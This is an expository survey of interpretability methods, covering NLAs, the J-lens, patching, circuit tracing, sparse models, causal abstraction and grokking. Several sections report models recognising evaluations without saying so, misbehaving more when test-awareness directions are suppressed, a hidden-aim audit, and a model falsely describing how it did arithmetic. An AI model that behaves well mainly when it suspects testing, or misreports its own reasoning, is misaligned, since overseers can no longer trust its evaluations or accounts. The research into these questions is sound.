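Labelled neurons and SAE features give the reader a list of parts to piece together. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model write a description of the whole activation. Kantamneni, a lead author of this work at Anthropic, had earlier found little benefit from SAEs.

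A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a token, and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor then reads only those paragraphs and produces an activation vector. Training minimises the squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction,

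L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where z is the description that the verbalizer wrote and AR(z) is the vector that the reconstructor built from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which means that it writes several descriptions of the same activation and training makes the ones with the best reconstructions more likely.

Untrained copies produced nonsense because the verbalizer had never received an activation as an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. They measured success as the share of the variation between activations that the reconstruction captures. This share is 1 − L/V, where L is the reconstruction's error and V is the error from always guessing the average activation. Training on the summaries alone gave a score of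 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions can suggest explanations that nobody was looking for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user even before the prompt reached the word "vodka". The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found that someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A probe would have been little help, since nobody had a reason to build one for the user's native language.

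### Why an NLA's description can be false

The training objective does not reward truth. The loss depends on a description only through the vector that the reconstructor builds from it, so a false sentence is not penalized if it leaves that vector unchanged, and it is rewarded if it brings the vector closer to the original. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which "rabbit" means whatever improves the reconstruction. The training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point make this less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

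Even so, many details in the verbalizer's descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. Such inventions usually fit the theme, probably because naming a plausible chronicle conveys "Korean court history" well to the reconstructor. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the reconstructions kept improving. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

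These results concern claims that anyone can check against the text, unlike a claim such as "the model thinks the user is lying." The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could make a good guess about what a model would be thinking at that point in a conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think guessing is less of a danger here than when a researcher asks a direct question, because the verbalizer gets a single activation and no hint about what the researcher hopes to find.

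### Test recognition that Claude Opus 4.6 did not write down

The most important use of NLAs so far has been to look for signs that a model recognizes it is being tested but doesn't say so. In a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and wrote nothing about a test. But the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

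To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, had the NLA describe the activation at each, and had another model judge whether the description referred to a test. A single positive judgement flagged the whole transcript. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of sixteen evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. It also flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using Claude for programming, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

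The flagging rule is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of transcripts would be flagged even if none contained test recognition. The low figure for programming transcripts suggests that the judge's error rate is far below 1% on that kind of text. But two in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the evaluations that barely exceeded 5% are weak evidence.

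The changes between conditions are more convincing than the rates themselves. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Pushing the model's activations toward or away from a "this is a test" direction raised or lowered the share, as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs detect unspoken test recognition but that the percentages are useful only for comparisons, so a score of 20% does not mean that the model recognises one test in five.

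An NLA can also miss what researchers are looking for. On the blackmail evaluation, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written statements did, and its descriptions of tokens right next to such statements often didn't mention a test. Results also depend on which layer the NLA reads. In the audit of the model with a hidden aim, an NLA reading a layer just before the middle of the network produced terms related to the aim, but one reading a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. Finding nothing suspicious at one layer is therefore poor evidence that nothing is hidden in the model.

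### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read activations without training a second model. An older method, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activation into token scores as if it had come from the last layer. This produces gibberish in early layers, because a direction there may not have the same meaning as in the last layer. The J-lens corrects for this by estimating how the later layers would transform the activation.

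A small change in the activation h at some layer and position alters the final-layer activations at that position and at every later one. For small changes the effect is nearly linear, so a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts to get one matrix J for each layer, and then compute

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h))

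where norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W is the matrix that turns a final activation into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranking tokens are the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt and keeps a general disposition to use the word.

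When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers. In the middle layers, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count went on, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, it showed the next token instead.

The lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. The J-space is the set of activations that are sums of a small number of these directions with positive weights. Gurnee and colleagues vary the maximum number of directions, which is somewhat arbitrary. They compare the J-space, which excludes most of what the model represents, to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience. In that theory, the brain makes a few items at a time available to all its specialised processes, while most of its work is unconscious.

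The theory implies that the contents of a workspace should be reportable, respond to instructions, and be usable in silent reasoning and many different tasks. The researchers selected the J-space only for the first of these properties, so it could have lacked the others. In one test, telling the model to introspect put words about introspection into the J-space while the model was counting. In another, according to Anthropic, the model could use "France" in the J-space to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and grammatically and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

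In safety tests, the lens produced words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model's output mentioned nothing of the kind. Removing the directions for those words sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. This adds to the NLA result by linking the unspoken recognition to the model's behaviour.

The J-lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. The comparison with the brain is also looser than the title suggests. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has no obvious counterpart to the brain's separate processors or to the loops through which they exchange information. They take no position on whether any of this involves experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside account that reproduces a small example on an open model,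 concludes that the results do not settle that question.

### Information that is present but not used

A concept can show up clearly in a model's activations without affecting its output. A lender's language model learned from text in which surnames are associated with languages, places and religions, so it may well represent an applicant's likely ethnicity whenever it processes her name, even if its decision depends only on her income.

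In the simplest case, the score for "refuse" is u · h, where h is the activation and u is a fixed vector. Moving the activation by an amount a in the probe's direction w changes that score by a(u · w). If u and w are perpendicular, the change is zero no matter how accurate the probe is. The probe's reading might still predict refusals very well across real applicants, because ethnicity and income are correlated in the lender's records.

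SAEs and NLAs have the same limitation, because they are trained to reconstruct the activation, including any parts that later layers ignore. The J-lens comes closer to showing what the model uses, because it is defined by effects on the output. But these effects are averaged over a thousand other prompts, so a direction that usually promotes a word may do nothing on a given prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers read this as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. To find out which number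 the answer came from, they had to use another method, which estimates how strongly each feature affected the output. Both numbers influenced the answer, but 491 had the stronger effect.

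## Intervening on the computation

The lender's engineer can change the model's estimate of an applicant's ethnicity by removing part of the computation, overwriting it with its value from another run, or pushing it in a direction she chooses.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a part of the computation, such as a neuron, an attention head (one of several units that work side by side in an attention step) or a single direction. If w is a vector of length 1 that points in the "ethnicity" direction, then

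h′ = h − (w · h) w

takes that direction out of the activation h and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged.

Removing a neuron means fixing its activation at some value, and the effect on the output depends on which value is used. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 4.8 and 5.2, and later layers use it as a constant. Setting it to zero would severely disrupt the output, even though the neuron carries almost no information about any particular input. Researchers therefore often use mean ablation, which fixes the neuron at its average activation over a large sample of text.

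An ablation can be misread whether or not it changes the output. If it ruins the output, the ablated part may have performed the step in question, or the model may depend on that part for everything it does. If the output stays the same, another part may have taken over, just as an applicant with a tiny income would still have been refused after someone corrected the bankruptcy.

Activation patching compares two runs. Suppose a researcher gives a model the prompt "The Louvre is in the city of" and an altered version with "Colosseum" in place of "Louvre", chosen so that the tokens line up. She measures the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". In this invented example the difference is 4 on the original prompt, which makes Paris about 55 times as likely as Rome (e⁴), and −2 on the altered one, which makes Rome about seven times as likely as Paris. She then runs the altered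 prompt again, but at one layer she overwrites the activations that the layer adds with those it added on the original prompt. The later layers carry on from there, and the difference comes out at 2.5. The layer has restored

(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%

of the difference between the prompts.

She copies only what this layer adds, because copying the complete vectors at every position would make the rest of the run identical to the original. She would then restore 100% whichever layer she chose, and learn nothing. The percentages for different layers need not sum to 100. If one layer identifies the museum and a later one retrieves its city, patching either could restore most of the difference.

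A researcher can also copy in the opposite direction, from the altered run into the original. Suppose two layers each supply "Paris" and either is enough. Copying one of them into the altered run restores the answer, but corrupting one of them in the original run changes nothing. If the model needs both layers, copying one doesn't restore the answer, but corrupting one removes it. A researcher who copies only into the altered run can therefore miss layers that are needed together, while one who copies only into the original can miss layers that back each other up.

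Steering adds a chosen direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αw

where α sets the strength. Researchers have used it to make models more or less likely to refuse requests, or to adopt a malicious persona. It shows what a direction can do to the output, which is weaker than showing what it did on a particular occasion. Pushing the lender's model hard enough towards "ethnic group X" might produce refusals even if the model never uses that direction when it reads real applications. A large α also produces activations unlike any the model normally computes, so a careful experiment includes a random direction of the same length as a control.

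### Tracing a circuit

Each of these experiments tests a part that researchers have already chosen. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for proposing the whole path from a prompt to an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

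They begin by training a substitute for the model's feed-forward steps. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of features, but it does not show how the next activation comes about. Their substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, predicts what a feed-forward step will put out from what goes in. The strengths of its features at layer k are

aₖ = f(Eₖ xₖ)

where xₖ is the vector that enters the layer, Eₖ is a matrix learned in training, and f sets anything below a threshold to zero. The predicted output of the feed-forward step at layer m is

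ŷₘ = Σ Dₖₘ aₖ, summed over all layers k up to m

so a feature can write to its own layer and to every later one. Training reduces the prediction error and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The substitute is a rough copy. On a smaller, 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder led to the same most likely next token as the real feed-forward steps on only half of the test prompts, which Ameisen and colleagues had chosen to exclude the easiest ones. For each prompt they study, they therefore add back the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, at their values in the real run. The result reproduces the model's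 output exactly because they built it to, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

Next they draw an attribution graph for the prompt. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from the tokens, the error nodes and earlier features. The contribution of feature s to feature t is the strength of s multiplied by the weight between them. If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 2 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 1.5, it contributes 3 to the "Texas" feature's input.

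Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. An algorithm discards the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then read texts that activate the remaining features, label them, and merge features that play the same role on this prompt. For example, three features for "Digital" in different cases and contexts become one group if only the initial D matters. This step depends on the researchers' judgement, and none of the automatic methods they tried could replace it.

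The finished diagram describes the substitute model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and compare the effects with the diagram's predictions.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". In the other, features for Dallas promote "Austin" directly, as a memorised association would.

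Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas group largely unchanged. When they directly suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

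They then traced the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find the California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the suppression experiments, because damage to a network can make an answer worse in many ways but is unlikely to produce the specific answer the hypothesis predicts. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

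The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer. It does not completely explain the original "Austin", because it does not measure how much of that answer came from the Texas step and how much came from the shortcut, the association with Dallas.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds numbers by combining the results of two sets of features, rather than by adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens as children learn to do. In one example, the first set uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. The second uses only the final digits, and includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

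Because the task is so simple, the researchers could plot each feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 instead of guessing the feature's meaning from examples. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last digit but left the rough size mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92 (from 6 plus 6), but the model answered 91. The routes for the last digit and the rough size are clearly separable, but the diagram does not predict every digit.

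When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the usual way people add, saying it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before and no such procedure, so the model's explanation of how it got the answer was false. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and developed the circuit for doing addition separately.

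The same final-digit feature was also active in unexpected contexts. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature was active just before the model predicted the year. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected from the circuit they had found on a toy problem.

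### How often circuit tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published a selection of these successes, and even in those they think they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They were judging their own method on prompts they chose, so the estimate is a poor guide to how often the lender's engineer could explain a refusal.

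The method often fails when the important step is determining where to attend. Given a text about "Aunt Sally" that ends with another "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because an induction head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one, since the method takes the attention patterns as given. On a multiple-choice question, the method traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct. For a disguised request for malware, the graph consisted almost entirely of error nodes. Graphs also include only active features by default, so they can miss cases where the model answers because something has switched off its usual "can't answer" features.

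Some of the tests are also weaker than they look. The researchers hold the activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, so the effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but far from perfect. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but much less accurate after many layers.

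Labels are another source of error. Even for addition, the researchers at first mislabeled the "6 plus 9" feature as representing any sum ending in 5, because they had only read examples of text that activated it. They could correct the label by plotting every possible sum. A feature that seems to mean "poor credit history" could be mislabeled in a similar way, but researchers couldn't check it the same way because nobody can plot every possible loan application.

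Others have since extended the method. An open-source package, *circuit-tracer*, lets researchers build graphs and run interventions for models with published transcoders. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through ordinary neurons, without a transcoder. Kamath and colleagues added a way to attribute attention patterns to pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended-to position. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes this as progress but says it rarely yields a simple circuit because the computation is spread over many attention heads.

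### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Interventions can also measure how much a model's good behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested, even if it writes nothing about the test. Anthropic's researchers found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations associated with fake or suspicious scenarios, and suppressed them during tests that gave the model opportunities to misbehave. The model's 2025 system card reports that it misbehaved more often with some of these directions suppressed, although not clearly more often than its predecessors did without any intervention. Recognising tests therefore seems to have been one reason for its good results, but probably not the only one. Similarly, harmful behaviour sometimes appeared when Gurnee and colleagues removed words such as "fake" from the J-space.

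Such an experiment needs a control, because any large change to the activations might make a model behave badly. Suppose a model normally misbehaves in 2 of 200 runs, in 14 when researchers suppress the "test" direction, and in 3 when they suppress a random direction by the same amount. The relevant comparison is between 14 and 3, and it would give the kind of estimate that cheema wanted Anthropic to publish for Mythos 5.2.

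A random control can't show what the direction represents, though. The things that make a scenario look like a test, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity for blackmail, also make it look suspicious. If the researchers suppress both impressions, the model may misbehave because it no longer registers that something is wrong, rather than because it has stopped suspecting a test, and they would overestimate the effect of test awareness. They could also underestimate it, because the model may represent the test in other directions that they didn't suppress.

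### Training networks with fewer connections

Circuits are hard to trace in large part because almost every weight in an ordinary model is nonzero, so each neuron interacts with many others. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving fewer nonzero as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

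They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else fixed at its average activation. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

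One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

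Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two open brackets give 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.02 among a hundred. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would omit the second closing bracket in a long nested list, and it did. They also made it add an extra closing bracket to a simple list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment beforehand. The long-list error also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability.

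Few results in the field meet the demand for falsifiable explanations as well as this one. The researchers used the mechanism to predict mistakes that would have been hard to guess from the model's correct answers, and the predictions held in both the isolated circuit and the full model.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the leading models. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

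To get around the cost, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They switched the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single, then used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. Its probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The two models therefore share some representations, but neither experiment shows that they use the same circuit.

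A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. Like Rudin's scorecards, these networks avoid part of the problem of explanation by being easier to read. A lender could conceivably use a sparse model for a narrow task, but it would not explain the chatbot the lender already has.

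### Causal abstraction

The Dallas experiments treat the network as if it were running a short program: look up the state, then look up its capital. Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it takes for such a claim to be true. It requires a mapping τ from the states of the network to the states of the program, such that every permitted intervention has the same effect in both. If N is the network, A the program, x an input, i an intervention on the network and ω(i) the matching intervention on the program, then

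τ(N(x, i)) = A(x, ω(i))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the program.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this kind of agreement does not show where in the network each variable of the program is located. A constructive causal abstraction also specifies the location by assigning each variable its own block of neurons, with no overlap between blocks. Networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers usually relax this requirement by first converting the activations into new coordinates, typically with a rotation, and looking for the blocks there.

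The standard test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a program that predicts the result. A researcher runs the network on the Dallas sentence and on the Oakland sentence, copies the block for "state" from the second run into the first, and checks whether the network answers "Sacramento", as the program does when its "state" variable is changed to California. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the program's. In practice, researchers find the coordinates by training them to maximize this accuracy.

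### Too many explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether tests like these pick out a single explanation. They used networks so small that they could check nearly all the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several programs can compute this. One checks that at least one input is true, but not both. Another checks whether the first is true and the second false, or the reverse.

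The researchers first searched for circuits that gave all the right answers on their own, then for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate programs and searching the network for places that matched their steps. Both programs fitted, with a combined 159 different mappings that had perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

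Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from programs. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping. Training a network on more tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

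Some of these explanations differ only slightly, since the totals count a circuit with one harmless extra neuron as a new circuit. But two incompatible programs both passed, and the network cannot be running both in the same sense. This weakens Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that a badly wrong account could hold up under interventions only by a miraculous coincidence. They could answer that they also require an account to match the activations at every layer, which is stricter than sorting a few neurons' activations into true and false.

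Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may convert the activations into new coordinates by any reversible function, however complicated, then under fairly mild conditions any network perfectly matches any program for the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every output is reachable from every layer, that the network is large enough to hold the program's variables in the right order, and that it already solves the task.

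This is because a sufficiently complicated mapping can perform the program's computation itself. Since the activations differ for every input, the mapping can in effect identify the input, compute what the program would output after the intervention, and select an activation that makes the network produce that output. The network contributes little beyond a record of the input and a way of producing outputs.

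Their experiments used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The program they tested identifies which name is repeated and outputs the other. With a non-linear mapping, language models with random weights matched this program perfectly, although they had never been trained. Small trained models that could not do the task also largely matched it. An engineer who used such a mapping could "find" an ethnicity step in the lender's model, and just as easily in a network that had never processed a loan application.

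### Restricting the mappings, and other replies

The obvious reply is to allow only simple mappings. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem does not apply if the new coordinates must be linear functions of the old ones, as in a rotation. In the largest language model they tested, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after training, and a useful test should distinguish trained models from untrained ones in this way.

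The restriction needs justification, however, because a linear mapping will miss any variable that a network represents non-linearly. Researchers have found such representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. That supports the restriction for now, but researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

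Linear mappings can also find causes that are not there. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes mappings that combine unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one grammatical task, the verb should agree in number with its subject, but a flexible linear mapping found a route by which the subject's gender controlled the verb. Pure rotations are less prone to this error, but they failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible mapping. No setting avoids both errors, so researchers have to check separately that the model normally uses the route they found.

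Another reply is to require that an explanation predict new cases. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or would work on unseen inputs. But they measured accuracy on examples held out of the mapping's training, and random networks still passed, so holding out examples of the same kind is too weak a test. The bracket circuit faced a harder test, because its discoverers had to predict how the complete model would fail on unusually long lists, with no mapping to adjust afterwards. The change from 1995 to 1998 in the journal citation is a similar test. There is no reason to expect a mapping that merely imitates a program to get such cases right.

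Méloux and colleagues also consider preferring the simplest explanation, but doubt this would be enough, because rejecting an entirely different account for needing one more neuron seems arbitrary. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and about combining several kinds of test.

Finally, researchers can accept that several explanations are useful. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make identical predictions. If two accounts of a model both let people predict and control its outputs, someone with a practical purpose may not care which is true. This works as long as the accounts agree about the effect of every intervention anyone might make, but the house-price and ethnicity accounts of the lender's model disagree about some.

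## Models trained so that the true cause is known

An explanation of the lender's model based on house prices and one based on ethnicity can both pass a round of tests, and the engineer cannot look up which is right. Suppose she has a tool that flags models that infer ethnicity. To judge how far to trust a flag, she needs to know how the tool performs on models whose workings are already known. Suppose it flags 90% of the models that infer ethnicity and 30% of those that don't, and one lending model in ten infers it. Out of 100 lending models, the tool would flag 9 that infer ethnicity and 27 that don't, so only a quarter of its flags would be correct.

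To measure such rates, researchers need cases with a known answer. Some use networks small enough to check an explanation on every possible input. Others give a network random weights, so that it has learned nothing for a method to find. Others train a behaviour into a model and ask investigators to discover it. Researchers can also change the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes.

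### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to do modular addition. Each network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. The researchers trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest.

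The networks soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on questions they hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Nobody had told the networks how to add, so Nanda and colleagues had to work out what method the networks had learned.

The network they studied most closely places the numbers around a circle. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the remainder takes care of itself because the circle closes. The attention and feed-forward steps combine the two angles with the identities

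cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and the last step gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This equals 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other answer. With a single value of k, though, the closest wrong answers would score cos(2π/113), or 0.998. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

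Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the weights and activations, then checked that the formula fitted the numbers. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and 433 of its 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula with a single value of k.

They also replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with values from the formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores seriously harmed performance, but removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%. That improvement is strong evidence that the explanation left out nothing the network needed, because discarding something necessary should have raised the loss. Finally, when they removed the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines from the neurons to the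 output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

The explanation also accounted for the sudden jump. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training, both with only the five frequencies and without them. For about 1,400 passes it memorised answers. Over the next 8,000 it gradually built the circle method, although its accuracy on unseen questions barely changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. The training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favoured the circle method because that method needs smaller weights than memorising does.

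Barez and colleagues describe how Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise, and "semi-grokking", in which it acquires only part of that ability. The explanation is fruitful by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standards.

The analysis took a great deal of manual work on a toy task, and the measures of progress came from the finished network, so researchers could not have used them to predict when the jump would happen. A complete explanation of one network also may not apply to another, even when both learn the same simple task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports a finding by Zhong and colleagues that transformers learn modular addition with one of two algorithms, called "Clock" and "Pizza".

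### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. In the results, activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared related to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual threshold, about one test in twenty gives a positive result by chance.

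*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. A "dead salmon" here is a network that contains no relevant mechanism, but for which an analysis still returns an explanation. Researchers have obtained such explanations with saliency maps, linear probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction.

The sparse autoencoder result comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. To grade each feature, a language model read texts that activated it and wrote a description of it. The language model then judged from the description whether the words marked in a text were those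 where the feature was active. The score is roughly the probability that it rates a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where Heap and colleagues replaced each word with a new random vector every time it appeared.

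That control suggests an explanation. Random weights scramble the vector for "Tuesday" consistently, so an autoencoder can still learn a feature that responds only to "Tuesday", and "the word Tuesday" describes that feature very well. Heap and colleagues counted how many different tokens activated each feature. In random models, most features depended on one token or a few at every layer, while in trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Training therefore produces more abstract features, but the usual score does not measure abstractness. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing useful from trained models.

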